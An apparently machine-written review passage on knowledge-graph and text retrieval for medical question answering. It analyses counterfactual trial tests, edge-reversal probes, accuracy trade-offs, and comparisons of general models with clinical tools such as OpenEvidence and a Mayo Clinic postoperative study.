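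### Clinical trials with impossible treatments

Plausible errors get through easily, but absurd ones should be easier to catch. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 203 clinical questions based on Cochrane reviews, which are expert summaries of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. The researchers used GPT-5 mini to replace the treatment's name throughout each question and its reports, leaving everything else unchanged.

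| Substitute | Examples | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up words | blirbex, blazik | 203 |
| Other medicines | penicillin, insulin | 203 |
| Everyday objects | bowling ball, SIM card | 203 |
| Toxic or illicit substances | mustard gas, heroin | 200 |

This produced 809 counterfactual cases. Three toxic cases are missing because GPT-5 mini refused to write them.

The team tested nine models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 405B, with four prompts:

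1. The question alone.
2. The question with the trial reports.
3. The same, with an instruction to be sceptical and to lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence seemed implausible.
4. The same as the second, with the model in the role of an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer.

The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". In a second version of the test, they wrote free-form answers, which another model sorted into the same categories.

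Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the substitutes. With the reports, they mostly gave the answers they had given for the real treatment, and they treated mustard gas much like a made-up word. The clinician role made no difference. The sceptical instruction helped somewhat, but each model's average rise in "uncertain" answers over the real treatment stayed below 13 percentage points. Larger models did no better than small ones, and neither did the one model with medical training.

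The written reasoning was little better. Once the models had the reports, up to 80% of their responses about toxic substances did not flag any problem. One response described a SIM card as perhaps a "flat, possibly absorbable" material. Another began calculating the result for the "ladder arm" of an HIV trial. A rare exception noted that cocaine would not be part of HIV treatment and questioned the article.

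A case study on the word "toaster" suggests how this happens. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using the internal activations of the model Qwen2.5-7B. As the model read the altered trials, the classifier at first labelled "toaster" as an object, but after about six mentions it consistently labelled the word as a treatment.

Some of these answers are not mistakes. A question that begins "Given these studies" is about what the studies found, so "higher" may be an accurate answer. Accepting a made-up word is also reasonable, since the name of a new drug looks like one. The more serious failure is that the models reported benefits from bowling balls or poison without a warning. Mo and colleagues don't argue that models should always resist surprising evidence, and they leave open when models should.

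This study used trial text, not triples, so its results can't show how often a model would accept a false edge. But they show that a model's general knowledge doesn't reliably filter out false evidence, and triples also reach the model as text. A triple might be less persuasive than a trial report because it has no methods or statistics and may name the treatment only once, but it also has fewer details that could expose an error. Researchers have tested graph evidence more directly by injecting false statements into a rare-disease graph.

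### Changing an edge to see whether the answer changes

To find out whether a model uses a particular fact, a researcher can change the fact and ask the question again. For the patient with asthma, the test might have four versions:

| Version of the graph | Answer if the model uses the triple | Answer if it relies on memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original warning | Avoid propranolol | Avoid propranolol |
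| Warning removed | The evidence does not settle it | Avoid propranolol |
| Warning reversed to "safe in" | Propranolol is suitable | Avoid propranolol |
| Same triples in a new order | Avoid propranolol | Avoid propranolol |

Both kinds of model give the right answer with the original graph, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The reordered version is a control that shows how often answers change when only the order changes. If an answer stays the same after part of the graph is removed, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have found the same information elsewhere in the graph.

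*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why a control is necessary. The study tested a system in which a model explores a graph and cites the entities behind its answer. On 25 general-knowledge questions that the model could not answer alone, the system got 19 right. With the cited entities removed, it got 9 right. With the same number of other entities removed at random, it averaged 21 right, although about 31% of its answers changed in some way. The cited entities mattered, but the 9 correct answers suggest that other parts of the graph could sometimes replace them.

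Researchers have also used removal tests on medical questions. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) compared the effects of removing nodes, edges and short stretches of a path. In 128 examples from the MedMCQA benchmark, removing a stretch of path had the most influence in 57, removing a node in 41 and removing an edge in 30. This order is unsurprising because larger removals take away more information. *XGRAG* (2026) scores each part of a graph by how much the answer's meaning changes when that part is removed. Such a score could understate a dangerous change, such as from "suitable" to "unsuitable", because the two words differ by only two letters and appear in similar sentences.

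Reversing a fact is a stronger test than removing it, because a model that uses the fact should then give a specific new answer. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (Sun, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on causal graphs, where an arrow means that one variable directly causes another. The problems are abstract, not medical. A premise lists which of several lettered variables are correlated or independent, and the model has to decide whether a causal claim follows.

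For 192 problems, the team built the correct graph and a second, equally well-formed graph that made the opposite answer true. A control version kept the correct graph but listed its parts in a different order. The model, Qwen3.5-27B, changed its answer as follows:

| What the model received | Altered graph | Reordered control |
|---|---|---|
| Graph and claim only | 90.1% | 1.0% |
| Graph, claim and original premise | 28.1% | 3.1% |

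When given only the graph, the model followed its content almost every time. Adding the original premise, which contradicted the altered graph, prevented most of the changes, though more than a quarter of the answers still flipped. The variables were letters, so the model could not draw on facts about them from training. The result is therefore a better guide to how models treat unfamiliar medical facts than well-known ones such as the propranolol warning. It also offers some support for supplying the source passage with each triple, as Hu and colleagues do, because the passage may contradict a triple that was extracted incorrectly.

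### When following the evidence pays

The more faithfully a model follows its evidence, the more its answers depend on the graph being right. In a simple model of this, the retrieved facts give the right answer with probability *q*, and memory gives it with probability *m*. If the language model follows the facts with probability *f*, whether or not they are right, then:

accuracy = *f* · *q* + (1 − *f*) · *m*

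Following the facts more often improves accuracy only if they are right more often than the model's memory (*q* > *m*). If the model always follows them (*f* = 1), its accuracy equals *q*. Suppose memory is right 80% of the time. If the facts are right 95% of the time, raising *f* from 0.5 to 1 increases accuracy from 87.5% to 95%. If the facts are right 70% of the time, the same change lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%.

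A prompt that makes a model more faithful to its evidence can therefore reduce both unsupported statements and correct answers. A model that could tell good evidence from bad would avoid this trade-off. GPT-4o did so to some extent in *HealthContradict*, where it often still answered correctly when its only document was wrong.

### Conflict warnings and source grades

Developers can try to make models more selective by showing them where the evidence is weak or disputed. The most encouraging results come from showing both sides. GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.5% when it received only the wrong document, but 94.5% or 81.1%, depending on the order of the documents, when it also received the correct one. This approach requires the system to retrieve the correct document.

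Yang and colleagues tested instructions and reliability labels with six models. These are the results for web search:

| Addition to the prompt | Repeated the false answer | Accuracy with true results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
| Compare results with prior knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Check conflicts by searching further | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% | 93.3% |
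| Label results "Low" reliability | 70.3% | Not tested |
| Label results "High" reliability | 74.9% | Not tested |

All of these helped a little, but the models still repeated the false answer at least two-thirds of the time. Asking them to compare the results with their own knowledge reduced errors most, but it also made them reject some true results. A label warning of low reliability lowered that rate by about five percentage points, but someone would first have to know which results to label. Hu and colleagues' tier labels for graded triples had no clear effect on conflicts.

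More specific warnings were not much better. Mo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash flag implausible or dangerous evidence, then gave the flags to two small models along with the trial reports. The models showed more awareness of the problem and were slightly more uncertain, but they still tended to accept the evidence. Models can also misjudge sources when left to grade them on their own. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), adding impossible statistics to a source's claim made models favour that source nearly as much as adding valid ones did.

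A program can also look for conflicts by measuring the model's uncertainty with and without the graph. *TruthfulRAG* (2025) uses entropy (*H*), which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers:

Δ*H* = *H*(answer, given question and path) − *H*(answer, given question)

A positive value means the path made the model less certain, possibly because it contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The system then steers the model towards the graph's version. This is the right choice if the model's knowledge is out of date, but the graph could be the outdated source, and entropy alone can't show which is. The same signal could instead trigger a warning or human review.

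Models often fail to mention conflicts in their answers even when those conflicts appear in their own reasoning, so having ordinary software add a warning may be safer. *ARCagent* (2026), a system for clinical questions, includes a structured register of conflicts between its sources. In a graph, a program could search for pairs of nodes joined by both "recommended in" and "contraindicated in" and print a notice beside the answer, regardless of what the model writes. The program would miss a false triple that nothing else in the graph contradicts.

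## When graph facts add to what the model already knows

A graph fact can correct a model's answer only if the answer would otherwise have been wrong. Current models can state without help that propranolol is dangerous in asthma, because labels, textbooks and patient guides all repeat the warning. Adding this warning to the prompt as a triple gives the reader something to check but improves accuracy little. However, no model could have learned in training that a particular hospital stopped stocking propranolol last week, so a single triple containing that fact could change the answer.

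A fact counts as known if the model can reliably produce it without any documents, and as novel if it can't. A fact's age is only a rough guide to whether it is novel. A side effect that one obscure journal reported forty years ago may be novel, and a model can sometimes correctly predict what a drug treats even if regulators approved the drug after training ended.

### The same program on exam questions and invented facts

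In June 2026, two researchers ran the same retrieval program on both kinds of fact. They loaded PrimeKG into samyama-graph, a database that supports graph queries and searches by similarity of meaning, and tested four models, from weak to strong, on MedQA questions. In one version, the program retrieved triples and added them to the prompt. In the other, a language model wrote Cypher queries, 82% of which succeeded.

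Neither version made much difference. Accuracy moved by no more than 3.4 points in either direction for any of the four models.

The researchers then built an artificial graph of made-up facts that could not have appeared in any model's training data. For example, the graph might contain (dravotane, treats, Hollin syndrome), where both the drug and the disease are invented. The models answered about 22% of the questions correctly without the graph, roughly the rate expected from guessing, and nearly all of them correctly with it.

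A third test mixed known and novel facts. The graph again raised accuracy on the novel facts from about chance to nearly 100%, but did not improve it on the known ones. Across the tests with novel facts, the gains ranged from 68 to 79 percentage points.

The researchers also tested a program that took answers straight from the graph, without a language model. It could answer both kinds of question, so the facts the models already knew were also in the graph and could be found there. Those facts didn't raise the models' scores because the models didn't need them.

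The average gain on any benchmark then depends heavily on its mix of questions. A simple formula shows how:

gain = *n* · *r* · (1 − *g*) − (1 − *n*) · *h*

Here *n* is the share of questions that depend on a novel fact, *r* is the probability that the system retrieves that fact and the model uses it, and *g* is the probability of guessing right without it. The last term accounts for harm from retrieval, where *h* is the share of the other questions that the model gets wrong only because of distracting retrieved text.

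With invented facts, every question is novel and retrieval almost always works. If *g* is 0.22, the gain is 78 points. The same program could show a much smaller gain on a four-option exam where few questions depend on novel facts. If 5% of the questions do, retrieval finds the needed fact 60% of the time, and distraction turns 1% of the other answers from right to wrong, the gain is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.75 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.013, or 1.3 points.

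### New drugs with informative names

Made-up facts provide a clean but artificial test, so the researchers also tested the models on 13 real drugs that regulators approved in 2026. The models worked out many of the drugs' uses from their names.

Generic drug names follow an international convention. The ending "-olol" marks a beta-blocker, and "-tinib" marks a drug that blocks certain enzymes and usually treats cancer. A model that has never seen a new "-tinib" drug can therefore make a good guess at its purpose from its name, which leaves the graph less to add.

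A drug's name indicates much less about its dose, interactions or contraindications than about what it treats. "Propranolol" identifies a beta-blocker but doesn't show whether the drug is cardioselective, which matters a great deal for someone with asthma. Questions about what a drug treats may therefore understate how much a graph could help with a new drug. The test can't settle this because it covers only 13 drugs, so each one accounts for almost eight percentage points of the score.

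### How far the conclusion holds

The researchers conclude that a graph helps only when the deciding fact was not in the model's training data. They consider the facts in public graphs redundant and think graphs are worth building for private or new data. The mixed test supports the first conclusion well, but the claim about public graphs goes further than the evidence.

Part of the difficulty is sample size. The tests used 150 to 200 questions each. When the same questions are put to a model with and without a graph, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

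1.96 × √(*c* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of questions and *c* is the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. If 10% switch, the margin is 4.4 points with 200 questions and 5.1 with 150. A true gain of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. Bringing the margin down to one point would take about 3,800 questions.

The MedQA result also has more than one possible explanation. The models may have already learned the medical facts. The exam questions themselves may have been in their training data, since MedQA has been public for years, so the models could recall answers without knowing the medicine. Or PrimeKG may lack the facts the questions require. Few of its edges record what drugs treat or when to avoid them, and an exam question often depends on a dose, an age or the best next test. If so, the graph's facts would be irrelevant, not redundant, and a better graph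 might help. The mixed test avoids this last problem because its graph did contain the answers.

The questions about invented facts were simple look-ups, as results from the version without a language model confirm. They don't test chains of several facts, where the case for using a graph over text is strongest. Accuracy also reached 100% when the researchers gave the models the plain source text instead of triples, so the gain came from access to the fact and not from its form.

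Both researchers work for the company that makes the graph database. Their MedQA result is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. Their advice to use graphs for private data serves that interest, although they also reported the plain-text result, which weakens the case for buying a graph database.

The central contrast still holds. In the same test, with the same models, one program produced a very large gain on novel facts and none on known facts, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. The contrast also fits the finding by Zeng and colleagues that QA-GNN scored about as well on MedQA with an empty graph as with the UMLS. MedGraphRAG's larger gains came with older models and a huge library of medical literature.

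A model that scores nearly 100% on the invented-fact questions has repeated false medical statements nearly every time. That was the right behaviour in the test, but it means that the models almost never rejected errors about unfamiliar subjects. A graph can therefore add most where the model is least able to detect the graph's errors.

### General models against two clinical tools

A much more public argument about retrieval began in the same month. Several companies sell doctors chatbots that search medical literature before answering, and they present the search as a safeguard against hallucination. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are two of the best-known chatbots of this kind.

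*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two clinical tools with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two public benchmarks, and the general models did better on both. The final version, published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, used newer models and added a third test, built from 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone Health had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT.

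The table combines exam and HealthBench scores from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* with physicians' ratings from the article's published *Peer Review File*. HealthBench is an OpenAI benchmark that grades answers to health conversations against criteria written by physicians.

| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 items, out of 100) | Real clinical queries (1 to 4) |
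|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

All three general models beat both clinical tools on every test, but some of the gaps are tiny. On MedQA, Claude Opus 4.6 got three more questions right than OpenEvidence. The HealthBench gaps are far larger, and the most useful evidence comes from the real queries. Twelve physicians rated the answers to those queries without knowing which system wrote them, with three physicians rating each answer. All twelve ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They often disagreed about individual answers, but usually by no more than one point on the scale.

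OpenEvidence scored lowest on clarity, at 2.84, and physicians often noted missing content or poor organisation in its weaker answers. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, which may have lowered its average if the raters treated a refusal as a bad answer. The team found no significant difference between systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but with only 100 queries it could easily have missed a difference in rare errors.

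The figures in the table describe products as they were in late 2025 and early 2026. All three general-model companies have since released stronger models. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's new model, Darwin, scored 100% on MedQA in September.

### OpenEvidence's objections

OpenEvidence attacked the article within days. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company asked the journal's editors to retract the article and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company's main scientific objection was contamination: the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions and answers in training. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, said in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that OpenEvidence had deliberately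 not trained on such material.

The company also argued that HealthBench rewards style. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. The company correctly pointed out that the team had added the real queries only after peer reviewers criticised the two public benchmarks, and it complained that the team had not clearly explained how it chose those queries.

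The reviewers had raised several of the same problems. The first version used only GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, so one OpenAI model was grading another on an OpenAI benchmark. In response, the team switched to a panel of three models from different companies and acknowledged that OpenAI's models might still have an advantage. They also agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

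The team replied to the contamination concern that the NYU queries had never been public, so no model could have memorised them, and the general models still did better. This is a good reply, but it doesn't rule out contamination in the MedQA scores, and outsiders can't check the full set of NYU queries because the team published only a sample. Kucharski also notes that OpenEvidence had earlier advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam, which makes its general distrust of exam benchmarks harder to take at face value.

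The alleged conflict of interest concerns NYU's own work on medical AI. OpenEvidence claims that the team asked for automated access to its system to build a competing product, and that the article "coincidentally appeared" after OpenEvidence refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests under the journal's rules. It isn't clear from the public record what happened between them.

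A more important objection may be that the team queried the general models through programming interfaces but typed every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because those tools had no public programming interface. Hidden instructions or length limits on a website could affect the answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) later tested some clinical products both ways on a subset of cases. Scores were always lower when the questions were typed by hand, although the two rounds of testing were on different dates.

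The HealthBench scores also remain unexplained. The PrimeKG researchers tried to reproduce them and got 90.9 for GPT-5.2, but only on an easier variant, HealthBench Consensus. On the full benchmark, leading models and even the benchmark's own ideal answers scored about 46 or 47. The researchers concluded that the published score of about 88 must come from the easier variant. Yet Vishwanath and colleagues told reviewers that they had sampled from the full HealthBench, keeping only single-turn conversations. Until someone reconciles the two accounts, the ranking is more useful than the scores.

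### A preprint with the opposite result

Palmer reports that three days after the article appeared, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers about a new comparison. The group posted its results less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's own users. The physicians didn't know which system wrote which answer, and each saw questions from their own specialty.

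The main measure is the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost:

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Source quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed their analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and they may not be typical. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin than its users did.

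Answer length explains part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete. OpenEvidence led on accuracy even when its answer was shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

The two studies probably disagree partly because their questions came from different sources. General models did better on questions that clinicians had put to a GPT system, and OpenEvidence did better on questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU questions tended to be short, while those from OpenEvidence were much longer.

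That explanation is incomplete, though, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. Vishwanath and colleagues had placed it well behind on the same benchmark. A likely reason is that the two studies used different judges. Vishwanath and colleagues had language models grade HealthBench answers against fixed criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues asked physicians which of two answers they preferred. When Feng and colleagues also had language models judge the main comparisons, GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the physicians'.

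The NOHARM benchmark is a third comparison, with less company involvement. It uses 100 cases based on real consultations between doctors and specialists, plus 1,000 variants, and specialists rated the possible actions for harm. Palmer reports that in the July 2026 version, four clinical tools that use retrieval made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. These results are good evidence against a simple rule that general models are safer or better. However, the benchmark rewards thoroughness, and a doctor who wants a quick answer to a narrow question may value something else.

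None of these studies isolated the effect of any graph the clinical tools might contain, and the tools' makers don't publish how they work. The studies by Vishwanath and Feng don't compare retrieval with memory either, because both let the general models search the web. They compare finished products, each with its own model, sources, instructions and style of answer, so a win for either side doesn't show how much a knowledge graph adds.

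### Private, recent and institutional facts

Both lines of research support the same practical recommendation. According to TechTarget, Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that hospitals develop models that draw on their own data and use general models for less sensitive work. A hospital has many facts that a public model can't have learned in training, such as which drugs its pharmacy stocks, which antibiotics local bacteria resist, and what happened to a patient at the last visit. Li and colleagues' strong results from organising cancer patients' records into a graph are consistent with this, since no model could have learned those histories in training.

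Recent changes to public guidance, such as GINA's correction of the salbutamol dose for young children, belong in the same group until a model is next trained. A model might already have learned the right dose from other sources, but a developer can't assume it has.

The simplest way for a developer to find out what the model already knows is to ask it each type of question several times without the graph, changing the wording and the order of the options so that one lucky guess doesn't count as knowledge. The developer can then report the graph's effect separately for known and novel facts. An overall average can hide this difference. In the earlier calculation, an average gain of 1.3 points could conceal a large benefit on a few important questions.

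Even when facts are new to the model, a plain document may work as well as a graph. If a doctor only needs to know whether the pharmacy stocks a drug, a stock list in the prompt is enough. A graph is more likely to help when the answer links several local facts, such as a patient's allergy, a current prescription and the alternatives on the ward. The model would often also have to combine a local fact with general medical knowledge. Its training may cover the fact that bisoprolol is more cardioselective than propranolol, but only the hospital's data can show which is available. The invented-fact experiment didn't test this kind of combination.

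Local data also need more checking than public data, because fewer people outside the hospital will see them. If someone enters 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg for a familiar drug, the model has some chance of recognising the error. If the error is in the dose of a trial drug that only one hospital uses, the model has nothing to compare the dose with and will probably repeat it.

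## Graph retrieval, text retrieval and unsupported statements

In the invented-fact experiment, plain source text raised accuracy as much as triples did, so a gain over a model with no documents doesn't show that the graph itself helped. To show that, a researcher has to compare the graph with text retrieval from the same sources, using the same model and instructions. If the claim is that graphs reduce unsupported statements, clinicians should check each answer's statements against the evidence without knowing which system wrote the answer.

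Two studies from autumn 2026 come close to this, but each lacks a different part. *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared graph with text but used a language model to judge hallucinations. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians look for unsupported content but compared its graph with a model that had no documents. Earlier results have similar gaps. Hu and colleagues' full system received guideline passages as well as triples, and in GraphRAG-Bench the gain in faithfulness depended on which model wrote the answers.

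### What counts as unsupported

Researchers count different things as "hallucinations". Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply the word to any output that is false, illogical or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, if the fault could alter a clinical decision. This definition compares an answer with medical knowledge as a whole, so the outdated advice on beta-blockers as a first-line treatment counts as a hallucination and the true remark about beta-2 receptors does not. A check against the retrieved triples would give the opposite result in both cases.

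Other teams compare each answer with an expert-written reference answer. This is practical when the systems retrieve different evidence but, like ReGraM's inconsistency score, it measures whether the answer is correct rather than whether the retrieved evidence supports it.

Results also depend on whether researchers count statements or answers. Suppose each statement is unsupported with probability *u*, independently of the others. An answer with *k* statements then contains at least one unsupported statement with probability

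1 − (1 − *u*)ᵏ

If *u* is 2%, this comes to 9.6% for answers with five statements and 26.1% for answers with fifteen. A system can therefore look more reliable on the second count just by making fewer statements per answer.

Most studies don't measure whether the evidence supports the answers. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care, 27 of which used graphs. Only 41 tested whether answers were faithful to the evidence, and 22 checked the evidence in fine detail. Human raters took part in 94 studies, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Forty-one studies used a language model as a judge, and 15 of those reported any measure to control its biases. Only six of the graph studies evaluated how well the graph was built.

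### A three-way comparison at the Mayo Clinic

Prabha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wrote 250 questions about recovery from surgery. Of these, 200 concern routine matters such as showering, diet and pain relief, and 20 describe possible emergencies. The other 30, such as a request for stock advice, are unrelated to surgery and should be declined. Three systems answered every question from the same collection of postoperative advice, and all three used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write their answers.

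The graph system matched terms in the question to as many as four nodes, followed edges for up to two hops and kept at most 16 facts, along with snippets of their source text. The text system retrieved the eight passages closest in meaning to the question. The hybrid ran both searches, then searched the text again using names from the graph facts, and merged the results into ten pieces of evidence. All three had the same instructions to answer routine questions only from the evidence, direct emergencies to urgent care and decline unrelated questions.

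Three clinicians marked all 750 answers right or wrong without knowing which system had written them, and the majority decided. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.854 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The routine scores in the table are calculated from the published counts for the other groups.

| Measure | Graph alone | Text | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 250 questions | 56.0% | 94.8% | 96.8% |
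| Routine questions (200) | 49.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Emergencies (20) | 65.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Unrelated questions (30) | 93.3% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 2.70 | 4.64 | 4.73 |
| Share of needed evidence found | 70.3% | 79.6% | 85.1% |
| Relevance of retrieved evidence | 62.5% | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Average answer length | 63 words | 135 words | 127 words |
| Average time | 6.7 s | 4.6 s | 10.7 s |
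| Hallucination risk, judged by a model | 0.436 | 0.132 | 0.108 |

Prabha and colleagues conclude that having retrieval matters much more than which kind a developer chooses, but their results don't quite support this. The graph system also retrieves evidence, yet it scored almost 39 points below the text system. The team also didn't test the model without retrieval, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of retrieval contributed.

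### Why the graph alone did badly

Part of the problem was vocabulary. The search did not match "can I have a bath?" to the node for shower restrictions, or "my scar is itchy" to the node for wound pruritus, the clinical term for itching. According to Prabha and colleagues, the facts were in the graph, but the search couldn't connect them to everyday language. Text retrieval handles everyday wording better because it compares the meaning of the whole question with the meaning of each passage.

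The graph was also simple. A program built it from the advice documents using fixed rules, with eight node types and five relation types, one of which was just "related to". The team chose not to connect it to the UMLS or SNOMED CT, partly to keep the sources identical across the three systems and partly because few hospitals have local advice already labelled with such codes. They regard 56.0% as a minimum for this kind of system and expect a standard vocabulary to raise it. That seems likely, but a standard vocabulary wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the linking programs that Zeng and colleagues checked were wrong or too vague more than half the time.

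The graph system answered 90% of questions about pain management correctly, but only 20% of those about nausea, sexual activity or travel, and none of those about diet. Prabha and colleagues suggest that questions on the low-scoring topics need explanations that combine several instructions, which isolated facts can't provide.

Poor retrieval probably isn't the full explanation, however. The graph system found 70.3% of the needed evidence, only nine percentage points less than the text system, and received about eight snippets of source text per question. Yet its accuracy was far lower and its answers were less than half as long. The model may have relied on the terse graph facts and made little use of the snippets, but the study didn't test this.

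The graph system's reported precision of 98.2% makes it look safer than it was. The calculation counts an error as a false positive only if the system answered an unrelated question. It counts the system's 108 failures on clinical questions as false negatives, as if the system had not answered. In nearly all of those cases, the patient would have received an inadequate answer. The paper attributes the high precision to the system answering only when it has a confident match, but the system abstained on only two of all 250 questions (0.8%).

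### Where the hybrid's two points came from

The hybrid's lead over text rests on five questions that it got right and the text system got wrong. There were no questions for which the reverse was true. If the two systems were equally good, each of the five would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the probability that all five would favour the same system is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The team compared three pairs of systems, so it multiplied this p-value by three. The result, 0.188, is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The hybrid would have needed seven such questions, with no losses, to get below that threshold.

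According to the published counts, three of the five questions were unrelated to surgery, and the hybrid correctly declined them. Prabha and colleagues credit good refusals to a screening step before retrieval, so these three are poor evidence that a graph helps. The other two were among 200 routine questions. The text system answered 197 of those correctly, which left almost no room to show an improvement.

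Whenever the hybrid abstained on an important clinical topic and the text system had a usable answer, a rule copied that answer word for word. The text system's answer became the final one for 112 questions (44.8%). If the program followed the published rule, the hybrid alone would have declined nearly half of the questions. The rule prevents unnecessary refusals but does not correct the hybrid's wrong answers, because it applies only when the hybrid abstains.

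The hybrid's clearest advantage was finding more of the needed evidence, 85.1% against 79.6% for the text system, a statistically significant difference. However, the hybrid also had an extra text search and room for two more pieces of evidence. A text system with the same allowances might have matched it, but the team didn't test one. The hybrid also took more than twice as long per question.

Neither system handled emergencies well enough to use without supervision. Each answered 15 of the 20 emergency questions correctly, and with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89%. Both failed on a hot, swollen, painful leg, which can indicate a blood clot, and on a sudden loss of sensation in an arm. Prabha and colleagues recommend strict keyword rules that direct patients with such symptoms to emergency services before any retrieval, and they want a clinician to review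 every answer before a patient sees it.

### A language model as the judge

The clinicians scored accuracy, completeness and relevance but didn't count unsupported statements. The hallucination figures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also wrote the answers. It read all three answers to a question together, compared them with the expert's reference answer and scored each from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to count only fabrications, contradictions, misleading details and unsafe advice, and to treat omissions separately. The team then converted the scores to pass or fail, counting a 3 as a pass.

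The "risk" is the share of answers that failed, which was 109 of 250 for the graph system, 33 for the text system and 27 for the hybrid. The six-answer difference between text and hybrid was not statistically significant (adjusted *p* = 0.77).

Prabha and colleagues also estimate a risk of 0.089 for the answers that the hybrid wrote itself. This assumes that the copied answers were as risky as the text system's answers in general, which may be wrong, since the questions on which the hybrid abstained could be harder than average. A simpler calculation avoids the assumption. The copied answers are identical in both systems, so if the judge scored both copies alike, the whole difference of six comes from the other 138 questions, a gap of about four percentage points on those questions.

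None of these scores measures whether an answer followed from the retrieved material, because the judge was told to rely only on the reference answer. A separate automated test of faithfulness would have measured this, but the team left it out after the software failed. The study therefore provides much better evidence about whether answers were accurate than about whether the retrieved material supported them.

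### No unsupported content in 78 answers

Li and colleagues asked clinicians about support. Their graph covers Chinese patent medicines (ready-made products of traditional Chinese medicine) for children with influenza. It has 3,211 nodes and 19,671 edges drawn from 142 publications. A language model extracted the facts, and people checked them against the original text.

The model DeepSeek-Flash identifies the type of each question and the entities in it. A program then selects a prewritten database query, fills in the entities and retrieves the matching facts with their sources. The model must answer only from those facts and report when they are insufficient.

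The team compared this system with DeepSeek-Flash alone on 80 questions. Three specialists in traditional Chinese paediatrics rated the answers in random order, with the systems' names hidden. An answer counted as having unsupported content if at least two of the specialists agreed that it contained at least one factual statement without sufficient evidence. They couldn't reach a decision on two pairs of answers, which left 78 pairs.

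| Measure | Model alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with unsupported content | 11 of 78 (14.1%) | 0 of 78 |
| Average accuracy, out of 5 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| Average completeness, out of 5 | 2.42 | 3.11 |

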